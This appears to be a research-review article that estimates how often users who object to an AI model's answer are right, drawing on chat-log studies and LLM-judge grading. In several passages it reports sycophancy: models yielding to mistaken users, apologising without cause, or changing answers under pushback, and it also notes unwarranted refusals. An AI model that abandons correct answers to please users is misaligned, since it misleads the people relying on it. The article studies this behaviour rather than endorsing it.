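# How often users who tell an AI assistant it is wrong are actually right

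## What does it mean for a user to be right about an AI's mistake?

When a user tells an AI assistant that its answer is wrong, either of them may be mistaken. Suppose a user asks for the capital of South Africa, the assistant answers "Pretoria", and the user replies, "That's wrong, it's Cape Town." South Africa has three capitals. The government sits in Pretoria, parliament meets in Cape Town, and the Supreme Court of Appeal is in Bloemfontein. The user is right that Cape Town is a capital but wrong to reject Pretoria.

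An objection is a follow-up message in which the user says or implies that the assistant's previous output was wrong. It is also a correction if the user supplies what they take to be the right answer. Some researchers use the word pushback, which Huang (2026) defines in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* as doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant said, or insisting on one's own position, so even "are you sure?" counts. None of these terms implies that the user is right. Researchers have rarely counted how often users are right, and counting is difficult partly because "right" can mean several things.

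### Two questions and four combinations

When a user corrects an assistant, whether the assistant was wrong and whether the user's correction is right are separate questions. People tend to conflate them, but every combination of answers can occur, even when the topic is as simple as the capital of South Africa.

| | The user's replacement is right | The user's replacement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
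| **The assistant's output is wrong** | The assistant answers Johannesburg and the user says Pretoria | The assistant answers Johannesburg and the user says Durban |
| **The assistant's output is right** | The assistant answers Pretoria and the user says Cape Town | The assistant answers Pretoria and the user says Johannesburg |

The user who proposes Durban has spotted a real error but replaced it with another. This can happen because it often takes less knowledge to see that an answer is wrong than to produce the correct one. A programmer who runs the assistant's code and watches it crash has excellent evidence of a bug, but may still be quite wrong about the cause. The programmer's message is therefore good evidence that the code is faulty, but the diagnosis in it could be another mistake.

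The user and the AI can both be right when a question has more than one good answer, or when the same answer can be expressed in more than one way. For example, a user who "corrects" the boiling point of water from 100 degrees to 212 may be thinking in Fahrenheit.

A user can also be wrong, for example by insisting on Johannesburg when the assistant's answer was correct. Some users know they do this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI (2026)* quotes a ChatGPT user who complained that the assistant agreed every time they pushed back, and added, "I'm not always correct."

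An objection is valid if the assistant's output was wrong, whatever the user proposes instead. The Durban objection is therefore valid and the Cape Town objection is not, though this may seem harsh on the person who named a real capital. This definition separates whether the answer was bad from what a better one would be, because those facts matter for different purposes.

Research on how people use AI advice has a similar four-way scheme. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* sorts cases by whether the person's initial decision and the AI's advice were right, and by whether the person then changed their mind. Keeping a wrong decision against correct advice, for instance, is called incorrect self-reliance. In all four outcomes, exactly one side is right. That works for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has dengue fever, because two sides that disagree about it cannot both be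 wrong. In open conversation, the user and the AI can both be wrong, so accuracy figures from yes-or-no experiments do not carry over directly to corrections in chat.

Many objections don't include a correction. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) separated messages that point out an error and help to fix it ("No, I wanted...") from messages that only point it out ("That's incorrect"). They found 18 of the first kind and 13 of the second in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats between people and language models. When a user says only "that's incorrect", we can check only whether the output was wrong.

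The difference affects how well a model can repair its answer. In a later experiment, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the same researchers (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers, generated simulated objections to them, and asked language models to fix the errors. According to an LLM judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person), a small model repaired 49% of the answers without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when the message included the fix. The researchers designed the objections to be valid and the fixes to be correct, whereas those from real users may be wrong.

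### Wrong by what standard?

Whether an output is wrong depends on whether it is judged against the facts, the request as written, or what the user meant. An incorrect medication dose is a factual error. An assistant that books a table for Thursday when the user typed Tuesday hasn't followed the request as written, and the user can prove it by pointing to the original message.

What the user meant is harder to establish, because some of the evidence is in the user's head. Developers still expect their models to understand it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes errors of execution, such as giving the wrong dose, from misunderstandings of the task, such as deleting all the files when a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop". In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the intended character of its Claude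 models, Anthropic aims for them to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. Anthropic also lists preferences that users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using.

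In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws the same distinction between an agent that does what a person instructs and one that does what the person intends. He gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. If Midas complained that this was a mistake, he would be right only if we judged the result by what he meant rather than what he said.

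A user's intentions don't always settle who is right either, since, as Gabriel points out, they can be misinformed. If a teacher believes that Johannesburg is South Africa's capital and asks for a handout saying so, the handout may match both what they wrote and what they meant but still be wrong. The written request can also be faulty. OpenAI warns its models that a user might forget a "not". If the assistant follows such a message literally and the user then objects, the objection is valid if judged by what the user meant, even though the user caused the problem.

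An objection can be valid by one standard and invalid by another. In an example from the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Suppose the assistant had offered a good carbonara recipe. It contains no factual error and meets the request as written. If the user wanted a vegan dinner all along, the recipe doesn't meet the request as they meant it, and the objection is valid by that standard alone. The user's diet is then private context, which is a fact relevant to the answer that the user knows and the assistant does not. The same words could also be a new request if the user decided on vegan food only after reading the recipe, in which case the recipe was not wrong by any of the three standards.

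Don-Yehiya and colleagues treated feedback of this kind as useful for personalising an assistant to one user but unsuitable for general training. To filter it out, they used a language model to classify whether each piece of critical feedback from real conversations would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The model classified 47.9% as feedback that would, and the rest as a matter of taste or dependent on the user's situation. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% correct. The 47.9% figure doesn't measure how often users are right, because the feedback included rephrased requests and requests for clarification as well as objections, and it was sorted by relevance to other users. But it suggests that a strict standard and a generous one could give very different results on the same conversations.

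Researchers differ on how to classify complaints that the AI misread the user's intention. Huang classifies messages like "I meant..." as repair rather than pushback, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) classify "No, I wanted..." as a correction. Many of these complaints would therefore be included in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count of corrections but not in Huang's count of pushback.

Huang had an LLM judge rate whether the assistant's position was correct, and notes that when the assistant had challenged the user, "incorrect" often meant that the challenge or refusal was unwarranted. The label can therefore apply when an assistant fails the user by refusing a harmless request, even if it said nothing false.

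Whether a user is right about a long answer can depend on how much of the answer is scored. Suppose a biography contains twenty dates, one of them wrong, and a user disputes one of the other nineteen. The objection is valid if the whole answer is scored, but not if only the disputed date is. Scoring the disputed date is closer to what most people mean by being right, but it requires the scorer to work out exactly what the user was disputing, which may be impossible if the user only said "that's wrong".

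### Valid objections and caught errors

The share of valid objections is the fraction of users' objections in which the assistant's answer was wrong by a stated standard. Researchers calculate it by collecting objections and checking the answers behind them. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate, which is the fraction of wrong answers that users object to and is calculated from a collection of wrong answers.

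If an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong, its error rate is 10%, whether or not anyone complains. If users object to 8 of the 10 wrong answers, the detection rate is 80%. If they also object to 12 of the 90 right answers, the false-objection rate (how often users object when the answer is right) is about 13%. In total, 8 of the 20 objections, or 40%, are valid. These users catch most errors and seldom object to right answers, but most of their objections are mistaken because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

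The share of a user's objections that are correct can differ widely from the share of errors the user catches. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a user who objects to all 100 catches every error, but only 10% of the objections are correct. If the user objects just once, to a wrong answer, all of their objections are correct, but they catch only 10% of the errors.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)*, the AI's advice was wrong in a quarter of trials, and participants could follow it or override it. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. If an override counts as an objection, about 32% of objections were valid, the detection rate was 39% (the share of incorrect advice that participants overrode), and the false-objection rate was 28% (the share of correct advice that they overrode).

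The experiment also shows that the share of overrides that are valid can rise while the detection rate falls. With only an overall recommendation from the AI, participants overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice and followed 67.8% of the correct advice. With explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of input, they overrode only 35.4% of the incorrect advice but followed 77.4% of the correct advice. On those figures, the share of overrides that were valid rose slightly, from about 31% to 34%. An override is an imperfect stand-in for telling an AI it is wrong, because participants had to make a decision in every trial, whereas someone in a chat can move on without objecting.

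*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In a chat, a user over-relies by letting an error pass and under-relies by objecting to a correct answer.

Errors that users don't mention are hard to study in chat logs because someone else has to find them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an older sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which annotators marked 48 errors but users gave only 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece of feedback addressed a different error, users remarked on fewer than a quarter of the errors.

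Sometimes a user doesn't object to an assistant's mistake because they share it. Huang paraphrases a conversation in which a user argues that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the horizon takes forever while the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant endorsed the claim, which an LLM judge rated incorrect, and the user repeated the argument in their next message. Someone who collected only disputes over the assistant's errors would miss this one.

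Developers care about this because follow-up messages are plentiful and take no extra effort to collect, whereas asking for ratings interrupts the user. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, another public collection of real chats, and found feedback in more than half of the user messages at later turns. Don-Yehiya and colleagues automatically extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback, most of them negative, from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Researchers have already used such messages to train models away from answers that drew complaints. This treats each complaint as evidence of a bad answer, and the strength of that evidence depends on what share of complaints are valid.

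## How often do users object, and what do they object to?

Published figures for how often users object to a chatbot's answers range from about one conversation in eight to nine follow-up messages in ten. They differ mainly because researchers count different things.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and counted the conversations where the user visibly reacted to one, for example by correcting the assistant, showing frustration or repeating the request. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted repairs, messages that directly correct a misunderstanding, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, counted all negative feedback in follow-up messages. Anthropic (2026), in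 *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, counted pushback in conversations where people asked what they should do in their own lives.

Liu and colleagues used the broadest definition of feedback: any message that comments on the previous answer or implies that it fell short. Both praise and a request to label the y-axis of a plot count.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where | How often |
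|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof | Visible reactions to a failure | WildChat | 13% of conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | Negative feedback | WildChat | 17% of follow-up messages |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Repairs | WildChat and Bing Chat | 18% of user messages |
| Anthropic | Pushback on personal guidance | Claude.ai | 21% of conversations about relationships, 15% on average in other areas |
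| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Any feedback | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 35% of conversations with a follow-up |
| Liu and colleagues | Any feedback | WildChat | 92% of follow-up messages, in 34 conversations |

The rate also depends on whether conversations with only one user message are counted. In 63% of the conversations that Potts and Sudhof sampled, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. If all the visible reactions came from the other 37%, users reacted in about 36% of the conversations where they could have. That is close to the 35% in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, although that figure includes a few users who were saying thank you.

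Some users give up on a conversation and raise their objection in a new one. Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of WildChat sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. A researcher who reads each conversation separately would miss these objections.

Simple word searches can overcount corrections. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of simulated users, identifies corrections in real sessions by searching follow-up messages for words such as "wrong", "error", "failed" and "fix". The message "great, now fix the footer" would match even if the assistant had never touched the footer. Carefully written definitions can also be broad. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, counts messages that supply missing information as corrections.

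Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that users built on or refined earlier answers in 85.7% of 9,830 Claude.ai conversations with several exchanges, though refining an answer is not the same as objecting to it. Users checked facts much less often, in 9.2% of conversations that produced no finished item, such as a document or an app, and in 5.5% of those that did. Some users may have tested the finished items outside the chat.

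### Four kinds of negative feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted negative feedback into four kinds, and Liu and colleagues later adopted the same scheme. One member of Don-Yehiya's team labelled 223 conversations by hand and found 92 pieces of negative feedback and 9 of positive.

| Kind of negative feedback | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
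| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |

The examples show that these categories are hard to separate. "Actually, I wanted..." counts as rephrasing a request and "No, I wanted..." as pointing out an error, though both users may be equally unhappy for the same reason. Asking for clarification is an even looser category, because it includes both users who doubt the answer ("Are you sure?") and users who accept it but want a detail it left out.

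Liu and colleagues tested how consistently people can apply the scheme. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, with two of them independently labelling about 54 of the conversations. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether feedback was positive, negative or absent, and 0.60 on the exact kind. People can therefore tell fairly reliably that a user is dissatisfied, but they agree less on whether the user is saying the assistant made an error or asking again.

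Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, compared with 96% of messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 88% and 99%.

These percentages are too high to use as general rates. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. They picked the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34, and nearly half of the follow-up messages came from the fifth turn or later. Their figures also conflict. The counts by turn imply that 83% of follow-up messages in the two collections contained feedback, while the results of their test on the same labels imply about 67%.

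The rise itself is easier to believe, because satisfied users tend to leave and the conversations that continue are more likely to contain an unsolved problem. Misunderstandings also tend to follow one another. Shaikh and colleagues estimated that a WildChat message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, and 30% if the previous message was one too.

Counting messages affects the share of valid objections because it gives extra weight to disputes in which the user keeps objecting. If an assistant makes the same mistake three times and the user objects each time, the log contains three valid objections to one mistake. A mistaken user who repeats an objection can also add three invalid ones over a single point.

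### How well can software find objections?

A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so researchers use language models to find the feedback. The models are much less reliable than people. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructions with worked examples and compared its labels with their own. By the researchers' labels, 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback (its precision), and it found 36% of all the feedback (its recall). When it also had to classify feedback as positive or negative, only 30% of the messages it labeled negative were negative.

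The model did better on short excerpts that always ended with feedback, where it found 69%. Much of the difficulty seems to be following a long conversation and telling which messages respond to the previous answer rather than move on to something new.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had similar trouble with the extractor they later ran on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M. In their hand-labelled sample, it flagged 134 pieces of feedback, of which only 58 were correct. It never used the label for messages that point out an error without correcting it, though the sample contained 13 of them. Huang's judge flagged messages less readily and found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set.

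Low recall can bias the results, because the objections a detector misses may be valid more or less often than those it finds. A detector that picks up a detailed correction but misses a curt "no" will over-represent users who knew enough to explain what was wrong, and such users may be right more often than the rest. With low precision, many of the "objections" in the sample will be ordinary requests, which are neither right nor wrong.

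### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

The studies of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly describe chatbots from 2023 and 2024. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and much larger. The Stanford team studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from between April 25 and May 9, 2026, which Anthropic sampled at random. The sample covers free and paid consumer plans but excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

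To protect users' privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote a list of questions, and Anthropic ran a tool in which its Claude models read each conversation and answered the questions. The tool then groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The researchers received only these descriptions and the number of conversations each one covered.

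The researchers had few ways to check the results. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a Claude model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until they matched every time. Because the wording was adjusted to fit those ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The researchers could not check any of the labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

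Shao and colleagues studied friction, which they define as anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards their goal, such as wrong answers, misunderstandings, unmet expectations and failed attempts. They found friction in 49.7% of conversations. If Claude can't open a link, that counts as friction whether or not the user complains, so this figure is not the rate of objections.

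The researchers also asked what had caused the friction:

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| User and model together | 42.0% | The user left out details and the model misread the request |
| Model alone | 38.6% | Limits on what the model could do (28.5%), invented information (8.3%) |
| User alone | 19.4% | The user left out details (18.8%), hostile intent (0.6%) |

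Summing the rows shows that requests with missing details played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction. Invented information was the main cause in 8.3% of them, or about 4% of all conversations. These figures suggest that friction arises far more often over what the user wants than over whether a statement is true.

The division of blame is only approximate. Anthropic advises researchers to treat the cluster descriptions as Claude's interpretations and warns that they sometimes overstate problems. Claude models also judged whether Claude or the user was at fault.

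### Does a productive challenge mean that the user was right?

When friction arose, users tried to fix it themselves in 72.9% of cases. In 49.7% they made what Shao and colleagues call a repair, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. Repairs include direct corrections of Claude's output, but also actions that aren't objections, such as pasting the text of a web page that Claude couldn't open.

The friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error, compared with 61.8% for repairs in general. Rewording was less successful, and when users reworded a request after removing an image, the friction was unproductive 40.4% of the time.

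The 81.5% and 76.8% measure how often friction was productive. The instructions to Claude define friction as productive if it leads to "clarification, refinement, deeper understanding, or improved output", whether or not the user was right. Suppose a user insists that Claude has miscalculated the interest on a loan. Claude explains the formula, and the user realises that they had forgotten about compounding. The friction was productive because the user learned something, but the objection was wrong. If Claude had miscalculated but kept repeating the wrong figure until the user gave up, the objection would be right and the friction unproductive.

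A third possibility is that the user is wrong and Claude gives in. It apologises and changes a correct figure to an incorrect one, and the user thanks it and moves on. A model that reads the conversation without redoing the calculation could easily mistake this for a valid correction.

The label "correcting AI factual error" has the same weakness. Despite its wording, it doesn't establish that there was an error, because the tool prompted Claude to describe what the user did and nobody checked the disputed facts. If an assistant accepts a false correction, the conversation can look just like one in which the user was right.

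In the study, friction was productive in 80.3% of conversations where users asked for a simpler answer, almost the same as when they challenged the reasoning. Someone who asks for a simpler answer usually isn't claiming the AI made a mistake, so this is another sign that productivity and correctness are different things. The high figures may largely reflect users who said clearly what they wanted and stayed to work through the problem.

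### Which objections can be true or false?

An outsider can check some objections, such as "that date is wrong", "this code crashes" and "I asked for Tuesday", by consulting a reference, running the code or rereading the first message. Other objections express a wish or ask for something that was missing. A user who says "I meant apartments" is almost certainly right about what they meant, but the answer is wrong only if we judge it by the user's intentions.

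In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' hand count, 31 of the 92 pieces of negative feedback (34%) said outright that the assistant had made an error. This is only a rough estimate of the share that made checkable claims. The true share could be lower, because some of those 31 users were describing what they had wanted. If all 18 messages with corrections were of this type, only 13 would remain, or 14%. The share could also be higher, because some requests for clarification are really doubts about a fact. Counting all 24 requests would raise it to 60%, but that is surely too high, since some of those users only wanted more detail.

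A third is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it is based on fewer than a hundred messages to older chatbots. The Stanford figures are consistent with it, since most friction involved a request with missing details.

Objections to advice are harder to classify. Users who push back when Claude comments on their relationships may be disputing its judgement or, as Anthropic notes, adding a lot of detail that tells only their side. An outsider can check whether Claude misread what a user wrote, but usually can't tell whether the user should leave their partner.

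Whether a user is right to complain about a refusal also depends on a judgement about whether the assistant should have helped. Such complaints are probably a small part of the total. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of the responses they sampled and were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages. Refusals matter more in studies like Huang's, which select conversations where the assistant contradicted the user, because a refusal can count as a contradiction.

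If about a third of negative feedback alleges an error that someone else could check, a study that grades only factual disputes leaves out most complaints. Researchers who grade every complaint have to decide how to score users who are right about what they wanted but never told the assistant. That decision could change the result more than differences in how well users spot mistakes.

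## What have checks of real chat conversations found?

Finding out who was right in a real dispute requires grading the disputed answer. Few researchers have done this for general chat, and Huang's study comes closest. Its figures suggest that when a chatbot contradicts users and they push back, the chatbot is wrong about three or four times in ten. Other checks have produced much higher figures, mostly because they counted any poor answer, not only false ones.

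### Disputes over something the user believes

Huang mainly studied whether simulated users react to an assistant as real users do, and graded the assistant's answers as a secondary question. The study uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated as their own. For example, if a user writes that Johannesburg is South Africa's capital, the assistant challenges the view by replying that the government sits in Pretoria, and endorses it by agreeing.

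Huang ranked replies by their wording and kept the top 0.6% as candidate challenges. He found candidate endorsements through a second ranking and a screening by a GPT model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then labelled each candidate as a challenge, an endorsement or neither, without seeing how the user responded. Huang took one reply per conversation and excluded disputes already under way, leaving 868 challenges and 953 endorsements from April 2023 to July 2025.

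An LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, labeled whether each user's next message pushed back and rated whether the assistant's position was correct. For a challenge, that position was the assistant's disagreement with the user, and for an endorsement it was the user's view that the assistant had accepted.

| What the assistant did | Judge's rating of its position | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
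|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted more to being contradicted than to the assistant being wrong. Among those who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant challenged what they had said, and 8.2% did after it endorsed what they had said.

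These rates are enough to calculate the share of valid objections. If p is the fraction of challenges that the judge marked incorrect, the overall rate of pushback is a weighted average of the two separate rates:

19.3% × (1 − p) + 23.8% × p = 20.5%

Solving this gives a p of about 27%. For every 1,000 challenges, the numbers would be:

| | Assistant judged correct | Assistant judged incorrect | Total |
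|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 733 | 267 | 1,000 |
| Objections | 141 | 64 | 205 |

So 64 of the 205 objections, or about 31%, were valid. This result is approximate because it was calculated from rounded rates. The widths of Huang's confidence intervals are roughly consistent with 600 correct challenges and 200 incorrect ones, which would put the share at 29%. The sample contained about 175 objections after challenges, so sampling error adds about 7 points of uncertainty in either direction.

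Challenges that users disputed were only slightly more likely to be wrong than challenges overall (31% compared with 27%). Users pushed back on wrong challenges 4.5 percentage points more often than on right ones, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance, so these data can't rule out that users objected to both equally often.

The same calculation gives about 30% for cases where the assistant endorsed the user's claim, but that figure is harder to interpret. The judge graded only the claim, and a user who pushes back after the assistant has agreed may be disputing something else in the reply or repeating the claim more forcefully.

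The calculation after challenges gives 46% for the simulated users. The simulator, a GPT model, behaved more like a fact-checker than a person with an opinion. Huang had a language model read 20 conversations in which the simulator disputed an endorsement. In 10 of them, the simulator had corrected the claim it was supposed to believe, which none of the real users did. Estimating the share of valid objections from simulated users like these would probably give too high a figure. Some of the difference may also arise because the judge and the simulator are from the same model family and are likely to agree about what is true.

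### A second judge gives a higher share

Huang also had Claude Opus 5.5 relabel 150 of the challenges. Users had pushed back on 13.8% of those it marked correct and 26.6% of those it marked incorrect. If 27% of all challenges were incorrect, as the first judge's labels imply, about 41% of the objections would be valid at these rates.

The share was higher still in the relabelled sample itself, where 17 of 28 objections (61%) were valid. The rates correspond to 11 objections to 80 correct challenges and 17 objections to 64 incorrect ones. But the second judge marked 44% of this sample incorrect, far more than 27%. The most likely explanation is that Huang chose the sample to contain similar numbers of correct and incorrect challenges, as in another of the study's experiments. If so, 61% is too high for challenges in general.

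Opus 5.5 may also be the stricter judge. If it would mark a third of all challenges incorrect, the share would be about 49%. With only 28 objections, the margin of error is about 18 points.

The two judges' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, which in a sample like this means they differed on about one challenge in four. A judge that makes random mistakes labels some of the assistant's errors as correct and some of its correct statements as errors. This makes the rates at which users challenge errors and correct statements look more similar than they are, so users may be better at telling the two apart than the first judge's labels suggest.

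### How typical are these disputes?

Every user in Huang's sample had already stated a view before the assistant contradicted it. That gave them an extra motive to object, since agreeing with the assistant meant admitting a mistake. Many objections in ordinary chat come instead from users who ask a question and recognise that the answer is wrong, or who run some code and see it fail. The 31% figure may therefore be too low for objections in general, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

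The challenges were also unusually clear, because Huang took them from the top of a ranking. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. People may object to mild challenges only when they are sure of themselves, which would make those objections more reliable, but the sample's four or five objections are too few to show whether this is true.

Some users leave instead of arguing. In a separate sample of 150 challenges that included people who never replied, 14.0% pushed back. The objections users voice will be valid more often than their private reactions if those who leave mostly realise that they were wrong, and less often if they mostly know the assistant is wrong and have given up on it.

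Nearly half of the 1,821 conversations date from 2023, and only 233 date from 2025. Current assistants make fewer mistakes than the models in these conversations, so users have fewer errors to correct.

The judge's labels also cover more than factual disputes, including unwarranted refusals and questions such as "are you sure?" Language models assigned all the labels, and Huang collected no human labels under the study's own definitions. The pushback labels have some outside support. Of the messages in a public dataset that the judge labeled as pushback, Liu and colleagues had labeled 88% as negative feedback by hand. The only check on the correctness labels is the second language model.

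### What happens when people grade the complaints?

Peng and colleagues did check complaints from WildChat by hand, and their result was very different. To build a test set, they took about 1,000 follow-up messages, roughly half of them negative. Two of the researchers independently checked the negative ones, and any complaint that either thought reflected personal preference instead of an objectively poor response was discarded. That left 948 messages, which means they removed about 50, or roughly a tenth of the complaints. By this standard, about 90% of complaints were justified.

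The 90% is rough, because "about 1,000" could be off by a few dozen messages either way. More seriously, the checkers were separating poor answers from matters of taste. A user who wrongly disputes a date fits neither category, and a checker who doesn't look up the date may well believe the user. The sample also favoured obvious complaints, because the model that sorted the messages had instructions to label them neutral unless there was strong evidence of the user's opinion.

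While building a collection of 186,000 examples, Peng and colleagues used a language model to find one kind of unjustified complaint, in which users objected after the assistant had rightly refused a sensitive request. It found about 572. The search covered only refusals, so the count leaves out users who were wrong about a fact.

An older check comes from *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which describes a public Meta chatbot whose users could give each message a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Crowdworkers later rated a sample of the same messages and agreed with 79% of the users' dislikes. This rule was lenient, because three crowdworkers rated each message and a single dislike counted as agreement. If the three had judged independently, each would have disliked about 41% of the messages that users disliked. Their opinions were probably correlated, so the chance that any one crowdworker agreed with the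 user is between 41% and 79%.

Under the same lenient rule, crowdworkers disliked 30% of the messages that users had liked. A user's dislike was therefore a sign that something was wrong with the message. But when crowdworkers gave a reason for disliking the bot's messages, they chose "off topic" or "ignoring me" in 73% of cases and "nonsensical" or "incorrect" in the other 27%, so the fault was usually something other than a false statement.

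The closest parallel to Huang's disputes is outside chat. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public web application where an AI reviews research papers and users can vote on each of its comments. As in Huang's disputes, the AI criticises something the user probably believes, since many users probably wrote the papers. Users voted against 283 of 27,587 comments. A language model classified the likely reason for each vote, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

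| Likely reason for the vote against the comment | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged a problem that did not exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct but the user dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The comment was valid but trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded an unreasonable amount of detail | 15.2% |
| The software had misread the text of the paper | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

45% of the votes were valid if a vote counts only when the comment was mistaken, including cases where the software misread the paper. Counting unreasonable demands raises this to 60%, and also counting trivial points raises it to 77%. The 45% figure is near the 41% from Huang's second judge, while the 77% figure is closer to the results from *BlenderBot 3* and from Peng and colleagues. Much of the gap between 31% and 90% therefore seems to come from differences in what counts as a valid complaint. Users who complain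 usually have a good reason, but far fewer of them have found a false statement by the AI.

A vote against a comment is a weaker sign than an objection that the user thinks the comment is wrong, because the user may only mean that it didn't help. Only 2.5% of comments received any vote, so the users who voted may not be typical.

### Do studies of sycophancy count mistaken users?

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with users more than it should, look at how assistants respond to pushback in real conversations. The available studies don't report how often that pushback was mistaken.

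Anthropic found that Claude behaved sycophantically in 18% of personal-guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. An automated grader assessed whether Claude stood by its positions when challenged, spoke frankly and kept its praise in proportion. It did not assess whether the users were right, and often there was no fact to check them against. In one case, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and an older Claude model changed its answer after the user pushed back, which shows that the model was easily swayed but not which answer was better.

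A chatbot's apology isn't evidence that the user was right either, because chatbots also defer to users who are mistaken, as Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. They analysed 10,536 messages from conversations that 36 undergraduates had donated. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of students using it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. They interpret this as satisfaction at having a failed exchange repaired, but a student who receives an undeserved apology may be just as satisfied.

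Potts and Sudhof labelled 100,000 conversations, but their counts don't show how often users who object are right. They looked for failures and then for users' reactions to them, so they left out users who objected to a good answer. The most direct method would be to check the disputed facts in a random sample of objections from general chat, but no one appears to have published such a study.

### Can a language model decide who was right?

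Because human checks are so scarce, it matters whether LLM judges can replace them. In their experiment on repairing faulty answers, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked an LLM judge whether each revised answer had fixed the problem, and compared its verdicts with human ones. Agreement was high for errors the researchers had planted (kappa 0.81), but not far above chance for complaints from real users (kappa 0.24).

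The planted errors were easier to judge because the judge received an explanation of how to fix them. A real complaint may be just "that's incorrect", so the judge has to find the error before deciding whether it was fixed. Deciding who was right in a dispute is a similar task.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also gave a judge pairs of revised answers to real complaints, where only one answer in each pair had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that answer in 34% of pairs when a large model had written the revisions and in 54% when a small one had. These figures are uncertain because a language model decided which answers fixed the problem, with the same weak agreement of 0.24.

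In a further test with planted errors, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between a repaired answer and one that was still faulty. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed the user's feedback. Models are therefore worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves, some of which a user may see easily. If a judge marks such an answer as correct, it counts a valid objection as mistaken, which would make the 31% from Huang's first judge too low.

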